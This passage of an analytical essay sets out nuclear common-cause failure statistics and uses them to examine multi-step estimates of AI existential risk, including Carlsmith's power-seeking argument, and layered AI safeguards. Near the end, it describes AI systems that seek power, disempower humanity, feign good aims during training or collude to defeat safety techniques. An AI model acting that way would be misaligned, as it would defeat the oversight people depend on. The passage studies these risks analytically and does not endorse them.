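| Period of the data | Both of two fail | All four of four fail | All eight of eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.91% |
| 1985–2003 | 3.1% | 0.37% | 0.014% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7% | 0.38% | 0.019% |

Between the first two rows, the factor for pairs fell by a third and the factor for groups of eight fell by 98%. Better maintenance is unlikely to have affected the two so differently, so most of the fall for groups of eight probably came from changes in method. If the later method is right, an analyst who used the 1998 factors for a large group overstated dependence many times over.

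Raw counts also suggest that shared causes seldom disable a whole large group. From 1995 to 2005, 25 of the 80 common-cause events in pairs of components were complete failures, compared with 2 of the 142 in groups of five or more. Fleming's original beta-factor model greatly overestimates the chance of system failure for groups that large if one working component is enough.

Some adjustments had the opposite effect. Analysts fitted a smooth curve to the number of complete failures in groups of each size. The curve gave 18 complete failures for pairs, compared with the 25 that plants had recorded, and almost 6 for groups of four, compared with 2 recorded. Using the curve's values lowered the factor for complete failure by about 15% for pairs and raised it by about 30% for groups of four.

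The NRC's published updates listed new generic factors from 2007, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder discovered that the software was still using those from 2005 by mistake. For pairs, it used 4.1% instead of the published 2.6%. The estimates were too high for years where plants had few failures of their own to outweigh the generic factor.

### A tenfold fall in shared failures

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep decline in common-cause events at American plants.

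| Period | All events | Per year | Complete failures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Most of this decline probably reflects a real improvement. The number of American reactors fell by less than a tenth over these years, so closures explain little of it. Plants may have become less willing to report minor defects, or analysts less inclined to see a shared cause in them. If that were the only change, complete failures, which are hard to overlook, should have become a larger share of events. Their share was 15% in both the first period and the last, though two complete failures are a small sample.

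Like β, an alpha factor is a ratio, so it does not necessarily fall when the number of shared failures does. The generic alpha factor for pairs was 1.7% in data from 1995 to 2005 and is about 2% in the current data set. The two sets share many years and the methods differ, so this is weak evidence of a rise, but there is no sign of a tenfold fall. A plant can therefore have far fewer double failures than in 1997 while its redundant components are still about as far from independent as they were then.

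The decline also makes the factors harder to estimate. With 25 complete failures in five years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.2 to 7.4 a year. With 2 in four years, it is 0.06 to 1.8, so the upper bound is thirty times the lower. INL uses a moving fifteen-year window, and its next update, due to start in 2026, will cover 2011 to 2025. At the 2017 to 2020 rate, fifteen years would produce about 50 events and 7 or 8 complete failures, which analysts would have to divide among dozens of combinations of component and failure mode.

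Because there are so few events, the generic prior has more influence on the estimate, which can stay high even after plants improve. With the prior that Degonish used for pairs, plants that eliminated double failures of a component would still need to record about 450 single failures before the estimate fell to 0.1%. For reliable equipment, that could take decades.

Analysts can discard old records to keep the factors current, but the choice of starting date can greatly change the results. When INL started its check valve data in 1991 instead of 1980, the alpha factors for failure to open fell by about 75%. New events can also raise the factors. Between the 2005 and 2007 updates, the data came to include twice as many events in which corrosion had stuck certain relief valves shut. The valves' factors for complete failure rose to between 2 and 21 times their earlier values, so an analyst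 using the 2005 figures would have badly understated the dependence.

### Different causes, different factors

Generic factors average over every cause of failure. But after an incident, the NRC often knows why the equipment failed and wants to assess how much the plant's mistake raised the risk. The industry objected that if, for example, heat had disabled a pump, the assessment should not include the chance that a maintenance error would disable the other pump.

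The causal alpha factor model sorts failures into five groups by cause and calculates separate alpha factors for each. The overall factor is the average of the five, weighted by how many failures each cause produces. Ma and colleagues compare the prior values for each cause with the generic priors.

| Cause of failure | Prior compared with the generic value |
|---|---|
| Environment, such as heat, damp or debris | 2 to 3 times as high |
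| Design, manufacture or installation | 40–80% higher |
| Human error or a bad procedure | Up to 25% lower |
| Faults within the component, such as wear | About half |
| Other or unknown | About 80% lower |

Across all causes, 1.07% of events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start disable both pumps in a pair. The figure is 3.47% for environmental causes, 1.94% for human causes and 1.52% for design. The industry's objection was sound, but using the specific cause instead of the average would make some incidents look worse, such as a pump failure caused by heat.

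Part of the contrast between causes comes from how analysts code them. Wishart and colleagues found about 438 independent failures but only two common-cause events in the "unknown" category. They suspect that analysts investigate shared failures more thoroughly or have better descriptions of them. If so, many of the 438 independent failures belong in the known-cause categories. Counting them there would lower those categories' alpha factors, which may therefore be too high.

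Splitting the data five ways also leaves little in each part. Risk analysts commonly express uncertainty as an error factor, the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would treat anything above 20 as undetermined and ask experts for a judgement instead. This would at least stop analysts from using numbers the data barely constrain, but the experts may not know more about how two valves fail together.

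### Pumps, valves and strainers

INL has had more success dividing the data by type of component. The priors for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower than the generic ones, those for valves are 20–100% higher, and those for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times as high. An analyst who used the generic priors would therefore overstate the shared part of the failure probability for pumps and generators and understate it for valves and strainers.

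These gaps shrink when analysts add actual failure records. The component-specific priors then give factors 10–70% lower than the generic prior does for pumps and generators, and between 20% lower and 100% higher for valves. Ma and colleagues recommend the component-specific priors for the next update, and prefer them to causal factors even for assessing incidents. INL plans no further research on causal factors for now.

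Differences between plants remain. Up to 2007, some plants repeatedly had the same problems, such as water in their compressed-air systems, while others never did. INL took this as a sign that some plants had failed to find and correct the root causes, and advised analysts to make plant-specific estimates. An industry average would overstate the benefit of redundancy at plants with recurring problems and understate it at plants without them.

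### Why extreme conditions need a separate model

Extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris in a plant's cooling-water intake, temporarily puts an unusually heavy load on equipment. It has the highest factor that Wishart and colleagues discuss. From 2006 to 2020, this category contained 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures, giving an α₂ of 21.9%, more than ten times the generic value.

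EPRI's reviewers argue that these events do not belong in a general factor. The factor treats them as equally likely on every demand, but they cluster in a few bad hours. Suppose a shared cause disables both of a plant's cooling-water pumps on one demand in 5,000, and half of these failures happen in storms that wash debris into the intake. If one demand in 1,000 comes during such a storm, both pumps fail on about 10% of demands in storms and 0.01% of the others. The average, 0.02%, is twice the actual rate in ordinary conditions and 1/500 of the rate in a storm. The storm may also cause the reactor shutdown that makes the pumps necessary.

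Wishart and colleagues therefore want analysts to treat such failures as consequences of the storm or debris, as they already do with fires, floods and earthquakes. This is right in principle, but Wishart and colleagues acknowledge that suitable models may need more research, since every plant has a different intake and history. If analysts removed the 21 events from the general factors before those models were ready, their risk assessments would leave out the hazard.

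### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant with six reactors. The emergency generators started, but about fifty minutes later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around four of the reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Only one of the thirteen generators kept supplying power, and the cores of the three reactors that had been running melted.

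Most of the generators used seawater for cooling, but three used air. Two of the air-cooled generators escaped the flood but could not deliver power because the water had reached the switchgear that distributed it. The third was in a separate building on higher ground, and workers used it to cool two reactors that had been shut down before the earthquake. Using different cooling methods did not help where the electrical equipment shared a vulnerable location, much as the cables had at Browns Ferry.

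Generic factors could not have predicted this. For a group of twelve components, the American data from 1995 to 2005 give a complete-failure factor of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If each generator fails on one demand in 450, the probability of losing all twelve to a shared cause is

1.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 40 million demands. This might be a fair estimate for bad fuel or a faulty maintenance procedure, but the calculation does not include the height of the site or the size of the waves.

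To model a flood explicitly, analysts estimate how often floods of each height occur and the probability that each would disable the equipment:

frequency of losing the equipment = sum over heights h of f(h) × P(loss given h)

If all the generators or their switchgear are below the water level, the flood will almost certainly disable every generator, however many there are. If such a flood comes once in a thousand years and always leads to a core melt, it adds 10⁻³ core melts per reactor-year, twenty times the total estimate in WASH-1400.

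The answer now depends mainly on f(h), and estimates of f(h) can also be badly wrong. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had relied on a maximum tsunami height of about 6 metres. In 2008 its trial calculations gave a possible height of 15.7 metres, but by 2011 it had not built defences against such a wave. Even so, investigating how high the sea might rise is easier than guessing a beta factor for twelve generators. Geologists can look for the deposits of earlier tsunamis, and engineers can respond to what they find by moving the switchgear uphill.

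### Failures shared between reactors

Risk assessments have traditionally considered one reactor at a time. But if two reactors on a site each have a one in 100,000 chance of a core melt in a given year, and a tenth of that risk comes from hazards that would melt both cores, then both cores are 10,000 times as likely to melt in the same year as they would be if the reactors failed independently.

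The ICDE has studied 87 events that involved more than one reactor. It has also begun to collect events that affect different types of component, often through the electrical supply or connected pipes. The nine collected so far are too few to estimate a factor, but such events can disable several safety functions together.

The American database is less useful here because analysts collect its events separately for each reactor. If bad fuel disables one generator at each of two neighbouring reactors, the records may show two single failures instead of one shared event, which would make generators look more independent than they are.

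Some risk assessments nevertheless apply the ordinary factors to generators or cooling-water pumps at neighbouring reactors. Critics think this is too pessimistic because coupling is usually weaker between reactors than within one. Their argument seems reasonable for maintenance errors if different crews work on the two reactors in different weeks, but it is much less convincing for strainers that draw water from the same stretch of river. INL plans to search the records of whole sites for shared failures of generators, cooling-water pumps, strainers and intake screens, and then estimate separate factors for them.

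In March 2012, before those numbers were available, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cool the fuel at every reactor on a site at once after an extreme natural event. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up depots with more equipment in Memphis and Phoenix, which are far enough apart that one disaster is very unlikely to affect both.

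## Multi-step arguments about AI risk

Plant operators have recorded thousands of equipment failures, so analysts can estimate how often pumps fail together. Nobody has a comparable record of societies losing control of their AI systems, so some people estimate that risk by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, judging how likely each one is, and multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant safety equipment made disasters look far too unlikely. The same could happen here if people estimate the probability of each later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

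### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a leading multi-step argument about AI risk. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

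| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
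| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and told readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Every percentage in the middle column is conditional. The 65% for premise 4, for example, is the chance of a trillion dollars of damage in a world where the first three premises are true. In engineering terms, Carlsmith followed one path through an event tree.

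A reader who overlooked the conditions could badly underestimate the final probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is harmless because he does not multiply their probabilities. But if no premise can be true unless all the earlier ones are, the unconditional probability of each premise is the figure in the right-hand column. Multiplying those six figures gives about 1 in 38,000, nearly 2,000 times lower than Carlsmith's answer, because it counts the doubts about the early premises again at every later step.

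Carlsmith warned of three biases in his method. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises were false, so the product of the probabilities is a lower bound. He thought such cases added a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

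As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original total. The two versions also show that he had allowed for some dependence. He gave premise 3 a probability of 40% assuming strong incentives, but 35% without that assumption. Since he put the probability of strong incentives at 80%, these figures imply only about 15% if the incentives are weak. The agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence, because he admitted that he had got used to thinking in six steps.

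### The "multiple stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thinks people should not make estimates this way at all. His main example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is 1 in 64, or about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

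Yudkowsky blames several habits. People multiply unconditional probabilities, or know they need conditional ones but adjust too little. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later article on the same idea, more cautiously calls the fallacy "purported".

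Defenders of staged estimates reply that the product rule is a theorem. If the conditional probabilities are right, the number of stages makes no difference. An analyst can split a step with a probability of 40% into one of 50% and another of 80%, and the product is still 40%. The danger is that somebody asked for the two new numbers will say 50% and 60%. An estimate can therefore go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different correction:

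- The forecaster uses unconditional probabilities where the rule needs conditional ones.
- The forecaster means to condition on the earlier steps, but does so too little.
- The forecaster treats optional steps as required, and so leaves out other routes.

A preference for middling probabilities mostly adds to the second error, because the correct probabilities for late steps are often close to 1.

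Silver's forecast probably involved one of the first two errors, but his numbers alone don't show which. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the later contests as they looked in August 2015, without considering what four successes would imply about Trump. The comparison with the markets is slightly unfair to Silver, because by March the traders knew how comfortably Trump had won and which rivals were left, while Silver would have had to average over every way of passing four stages. Still, it is hard to believe the right average was as low as 25%.

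Arbital suggests that the last stage, a fight at the party convention, was optional, since Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. The answer is the same if we keep the stage and say that a candidate with enough delegates has a probability of nearly 1 of passing it.

One striking failure does not show that the method is biased. A forecaster who correctly gives each of fifty events a 2% chance should expect about one of them to happen, and people will remember that one.

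Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later) would work. He accused Kaufman of using unconditional probabilities and ignoring other routes to success. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that the other routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of staged estimates, and to know whether they had been useful, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

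A commenter who partly defended Yudkowsky raised a better objection. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would find a way to revive people. Kaufman had to adjust about thirty probabilities for such possibilities, so he could easily have adjusted them too little. Nobody showed that he had made either of the errors Yudkowsky accused him of.

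### A shared driver

A large cryonics industry would be a shared driver, an underlying condition that moves the probabilities of several steps together. An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps. In one kind of world, perhaps one where AI systems are very hard to control, each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other kind it has a probability of 0.3. The forecaster thinks the two kinds equally likely, and within each of them the steps are independent. The probability of all five is then

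½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = ½ × 0.590 + ½ × 0.002 = 0.296

The average probability of each step is 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or 0.078, which is 3.8 times too low. (This is the mathematics of the Eckhardt–Lee model, with kinds of world in place of easy and hard inputs.)

The forecaster can also get the right answer one step at a time. Each step that happens is evidence that the forecaster is in the more dangerous world, so it raises the probability of the next step.

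| Step | Average probability | Probability if all earlier steps happened | Chance, after this step, of being in the more dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.750 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.840 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.879 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.893 | 99.6% |

The product of the third column is 0.296. A forecaster who moved only halfway from the second column to the third at each step would get 0.16, about half the true value. This error, conditioning too little, is hard for others to detect because the forecaster's numbers rise from step to step and look conditional.

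The error is in the other direction if any one of the five steps is enough to cause a catastrophe. The probability that at least one happens is

½ × (1 − 0.1⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 0.916

An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 1 − 0.4⁵, or 0.990, which puts the chance of escaping every step at 1%. The real chance is 8.4%. Some arguments about AI have this form. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's argument with a later one by Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions could bring about the catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of escaping each condition, without allowing for what the conditions have in common, could overstate the risk.

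### Soares's criticism of the report

Soares (2021), a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier criticised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gives the three premises of the shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about even odds, which produces roughly 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Because Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

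Carlsmith's estimate fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%, when he went from six steps to three. If the number of steps had determined his answer, it should have risen about eightfold. Soares tried the same test on himself and got 69% with six steps and 77% with three. He took the difference as a sign that even he had conditioned too little. Both men knew their earlier answers, so neither test is very informative, but an effect of about a tenth cannot account for much of the gap between 5% and 77%.

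Most of that gap comes from disagreements about the world. Soares doubted that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone, because he thought few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. He also expected society to ignore any warning it got, and cited its response to the coronavirus pandemic. Someone who holds these views will give premise 5 a high probability, regardless of how well Carlsmith conditioned on premise 4.

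In replies printed with the criticism, Carlsmith conceded part of the point, saying he had been considering raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a greater correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete loss of human power. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%. His concession is the best evidence in the exchange that he had conditioned too little, and is stronger than the argument about even odds.

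Some of the dependence between the steps makes catastrophe less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that AI systems are hard to control, but it would also frighten people into trying harder to control them. Carlsmith expected product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and pointed out that nuclear accidents had helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. The probability for premise 5 has to include both effects, and a critic who argues only that the steps have a common driver leaves out the second.

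Soares thought that a world which had passed the first one or two stages probably contained some cause that made the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agreed, and said that a good argument should make such a cause a separate premise. His candidates included very rapid AI progress and a generally incompetent civilisation. But he saw little connection between how hard AI systems are to control and how soon they arrive. His proposal is similar to how nuclear analysts take a known cause out of the beta factor and draw it in the fault tree. It makes the dependence visible and lets people debate the cause directly.

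Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a long list of conditions, while survival needed only one of them to fail. To illustrate the opposite choice, he made survival depend on humanity having twenty years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gave a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. If it did so in a fifth of the other cases, for example, its chance of survival would be 38%. Soares had treated optional steps as required, though he did not endorse the numbers.

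The same error could affect Carlsmith's own estimate, since companies might deploy dangerous systems by accident or without strong incentives. He doubted that such routes made up anything close to half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would be too low by a factor of two.

### A blogger's five stages

The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% risk of extinction from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that its makers did not intend. Max Harms, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply that sets out the estimate. The blogger saw five ways to escape:

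1. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents.
2. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment.
3. If it does not, there is a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods succeed.
4. If they fail too, there is a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the AI down.
5. If nobody shuts it down, there is a 20% chance that it cannot disempower humanity.

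The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Most of the five are safeguards, and a catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so the estimate has the same form as a failure calculation for redundant equipment.

The blogger knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages" and that people can also err in the other direction by committing the conjunction fallacy, in which they forget that an argument with many uncertain parts is less likely to be right than any one of them. He thought Silver's stages were different because a candidate who had passed the first three would very probably pass the rest. This is a fair defence of the method, and Harms grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but the blogger's intention to condition does not show that he conditioned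 enough.

Harms makes his strongest point about the second and third stages. The blogger expected ordinary training to work partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards an AI for responses that people prefer. He then listed reinforcement learning again as a reason for optimism about the third stage, although that stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Harms calls this double counting, and it is an example of conditioning too little. If the failure of ordinary training should have reduced the more sophisticated methods' chance of success from 70% to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%.

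The blogger had also written about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by how such things usually go instead of by its details. In Harms's example of where this can lead, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. That implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. A long list of steps can therefore inflate a risk as easily as shrink one, if a single failure is enough to cause the disaster.

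Harms also accuses the blogger of leaving out other routes, such as people using an obedient AI to do something terrible. This charge is weaker, because the blogger's 2.6% was explicitly for misalignment, not for all the danger from AI, and elsewhere in his review he had put the probability of misuse at 8%.

| Who criticised whom | Unconditional probabilities | Too little conditioning | Optional steps treated as required |
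|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on Silver | Possible | Possible | Made no difference |
| Yudkowsky on Kaufman | Kaufman denied it | Plausible | Asserted, not shown |
| Soares on Carlsmith | No | Partly conceded for premise 5 | Conceded, probably small |
| Harms on Bentham's Bulldog | No | Shown for one pair of stages | Mostly a matter of scope |

### What the reviewers' answers show

Soares was one of twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, most of whom gave their own probability for every premise. Their overall estimates ranged from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. A 2023 analysis found that reviewers who thought one premise likely tended to think the others likely too, with positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises.

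If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, two or fewer would be negative only about 0.4% of the time. But all 15 came from the same few people and the same six sets of answers, so they were not independent, as the analysis's author acknowledged. The pattern is suggestive, but the 0.4% should not be taken literally.

Correlation between people's answers is also different from dependence within one person's beliefs. Suppose Anna gives two premises 90% each, the second on the assumption that the first is true, and Ben gives them 20% each in the same way. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but each may believe the premises are independent, and the right products are 81% for Anna and 4% for Ben. If a hundred reviewers instead gave identical answers, there would be no correlation to measure, even if they all believed that the first premise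 made the second almost certain. The 13 positive correlations therefore don't show that any single reviewer's product was too low.

They do matter when combining the reviewers' answers. An observer who can't tell whether Anna or Ben is right should multiply each reviewer's probabilities and then average the two products, which gives 42.5%. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each premise first gives 55% for each, and a product of only 30%. The observer's uncertainty about whom to believe is a shared driver, because whoever is right about one premise is probably right about the other.

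Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities and then averaging the nine results gives 11%, but averaging the probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%. The second method gives a lower figure because it weights the reviewers equally at every premise. If the first four premises came true, an observer who had trusted all nine equally at the start should give more weight to the reviewers who had thought this likely. The nine reviewers' average probability for premise 5 is 53%, but with the new weights it is 74%.

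The 11% is not a reliable estimate of the risk either, because two of the nine reviewers account for almost three quarters of it. The median of all nine reviewers' estimates is 3.5%. With so few reviewers, the choice of whom to ask affects the result at least as much as the choice of average.

In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, considered the same premises. Their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. A fivefold difference can arise even if each forecaster's answers are consistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

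### How far the engineering analogy goes

Carlsmith's premises have the same logical form as a minimal cut set, and in both cases shared causes raise the probability of the whole conjunction. It is therefore useful to ask what the premises have in common, as engineers habitually do with component failures.

The possible error is much smaller in Carlsmith's argument, though, because his probabilities are middling, between 40% and 95%. Even if he had wrongly multiplied unconditional figures, the probability that all the premises are true could not exceed that of the least likely premise, 40%, which is eight times his product. Engineers found errors by factors of many thousands. If one cause were behind every failure of the three feedwater pumps, the true probability of losing them all would be more than 300,000 times the product of their separate probabilities.

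The correction is also harder to make, because there are no failures to count. The kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes would happen at most once, and nobody could use it to improve the next estimate. There might be data on some of the earlier steps, such as how often developers find and fix unintended behaviour before it does harm. But that data would come from weaker systems than the ones in the argument, and a good record might not carry over, just as software that worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5.

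The most important difference is that a forecaster's probabilities may already include the dependence, whereas an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of three pumps knows that the rates are unconditional, because each comes from counting one pump's failures. If the forecaster's probabilities do include it, raising Carlsmith's 5% by a general factor for shared causes would count the dependence twice. A critic therefore has to find a particular premise whose probability is too low given the ones before it. Harms did this with the blogger's second and third stages, and Carlsmith came close to doing it with his own premise 5.

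Because Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, a reader who now regards his first two premises as settled can drop them and multiply his original figures for the other four, which gives about 10%. The result should be higher still if a shared cause links the premises more closely than he allowed for.

### A flaw in the argument as a shared cause

One thing can affect every premise together, which is a mistake in the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made an arithmetical error. In full, the probability of a disaster X is

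P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed one) × P(flawed)

The second term behaves like the shared part, βQ, in the beta-factor model. Adding safeguards to the calculation shrinks the first term, but it doesn't change the second if the flaw affects all the safeguards.

General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown shows how much larger the second term can be than the first. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that the company was wrong to treat the failures as independent, and that if it was wrong, E. P. Epler's estimate of one in a thousand was right. The second term alone is then one in a million, which is 400 million times the company's figure. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because physicists had calculated extremely low probabilities that it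 would cause a catastrophe.

The same problem affects the lowest estimates of AI risk. One reviewer's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 1 in 5 million. If there is a 1% chance that this reviewer's reasoning is mistaken and Carlsmith's 5% estimate is right, the risk is at least 1 in 2,000. Defending the reviewer's figure therefore requires being almost certain of the whole argument behind it.

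Carlsmith's own estimate is much less sensitive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his argument is badly flawed. If the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls from 5% to 4.2%, and if it is 20%, the estimate rises to 8%. He also said he had tried to include some general doubts of this kind in his probabilities, so a reader who adjusts for them may count them twice.

A flaw in a safety calculation usually means the danger is greater than the analyst thought, but a flaw in Carlsmith's argument may well mean the danger is smaller, because he is arguing that a danger exists. Thorstad claims to have found such a flaw. He argues that premises 3 and 4 both rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because power helps achieve almost any goal. In his view, the argument needs a far stronger claim, that many intelligent agents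 would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things as well.

His objection identifies a real gap, since showing that power is useful does not show that an AI would seek it at any cost. As evidence that AI would hold back, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do.

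Whoever is right, a shared foundation affects how much a single finding should change people's estimates. Suppose a reader is 60% confident in the strong claim. If it is true, premise 3 has a probability of 60%, and premise 4 has a probability of 70% given premise 3. If it is false, both figures are 10%. Averaged over the two cases, premise 3 has a probability of 40%, and premise 4 has a probability of 64% given premise 3. These are almost exactly Carlsmith's numbers, and with his figures for the other premises the total is again about 5%. But that 5% is a weighted average of 8% if the strong claim is true and 0.2% if it is false. Showing that the claim is false would therefore reduce the estimate about 25-fold, even though the probabilities of four of the six premises would not change.

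## Layered safeguards for AI systems

A common reason for optimism about AI is that a catastrophe would require many safeguards to fail at once. Developers train a model to behave well, test it, limit what it can access and monitor what it does. The argument relies on redundancy, like the claim that three feedwater pumps will not all fail to start. Safety engineers use the term defence in depth for several successive protections, each meant to hold if the others fail.

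*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safeguards, each of which fails with probability 0.1. It calculates the probability that all ten fail if the failures are independent (10⁻¹⁰) and if they are perfectly correlated (0.1). The beta-factor model covers the cases in between.

| Assumption about the ten safeguards | Probability that all ten fail |
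|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% of failures are shared (β = 0.01) | 0.001 |
| 10% of failures are shared (β = 0.1) | 0.01 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1 |

If β is 0.1, all ten safeguards are a hundred million times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. Two safeguards alone would fail together with probability 0.018, so adding the other eight reduces the risk by less than half. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured β for techniques meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

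The argument also assumes that each safeguard could prevent the catastrophe alone. If one protects against theft of the model and another against misuse by customers, neither is a backup for the other, so the failure of either may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

Dung and Mai examined how far seven AI safety techniques share the same weaknesses. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback and a variant that uses feedback from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist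 AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

For each technique, they judged whether any of seven conditions would give it a real chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay what the technique costs | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate unclear) |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
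| Models learn early in training to feign good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
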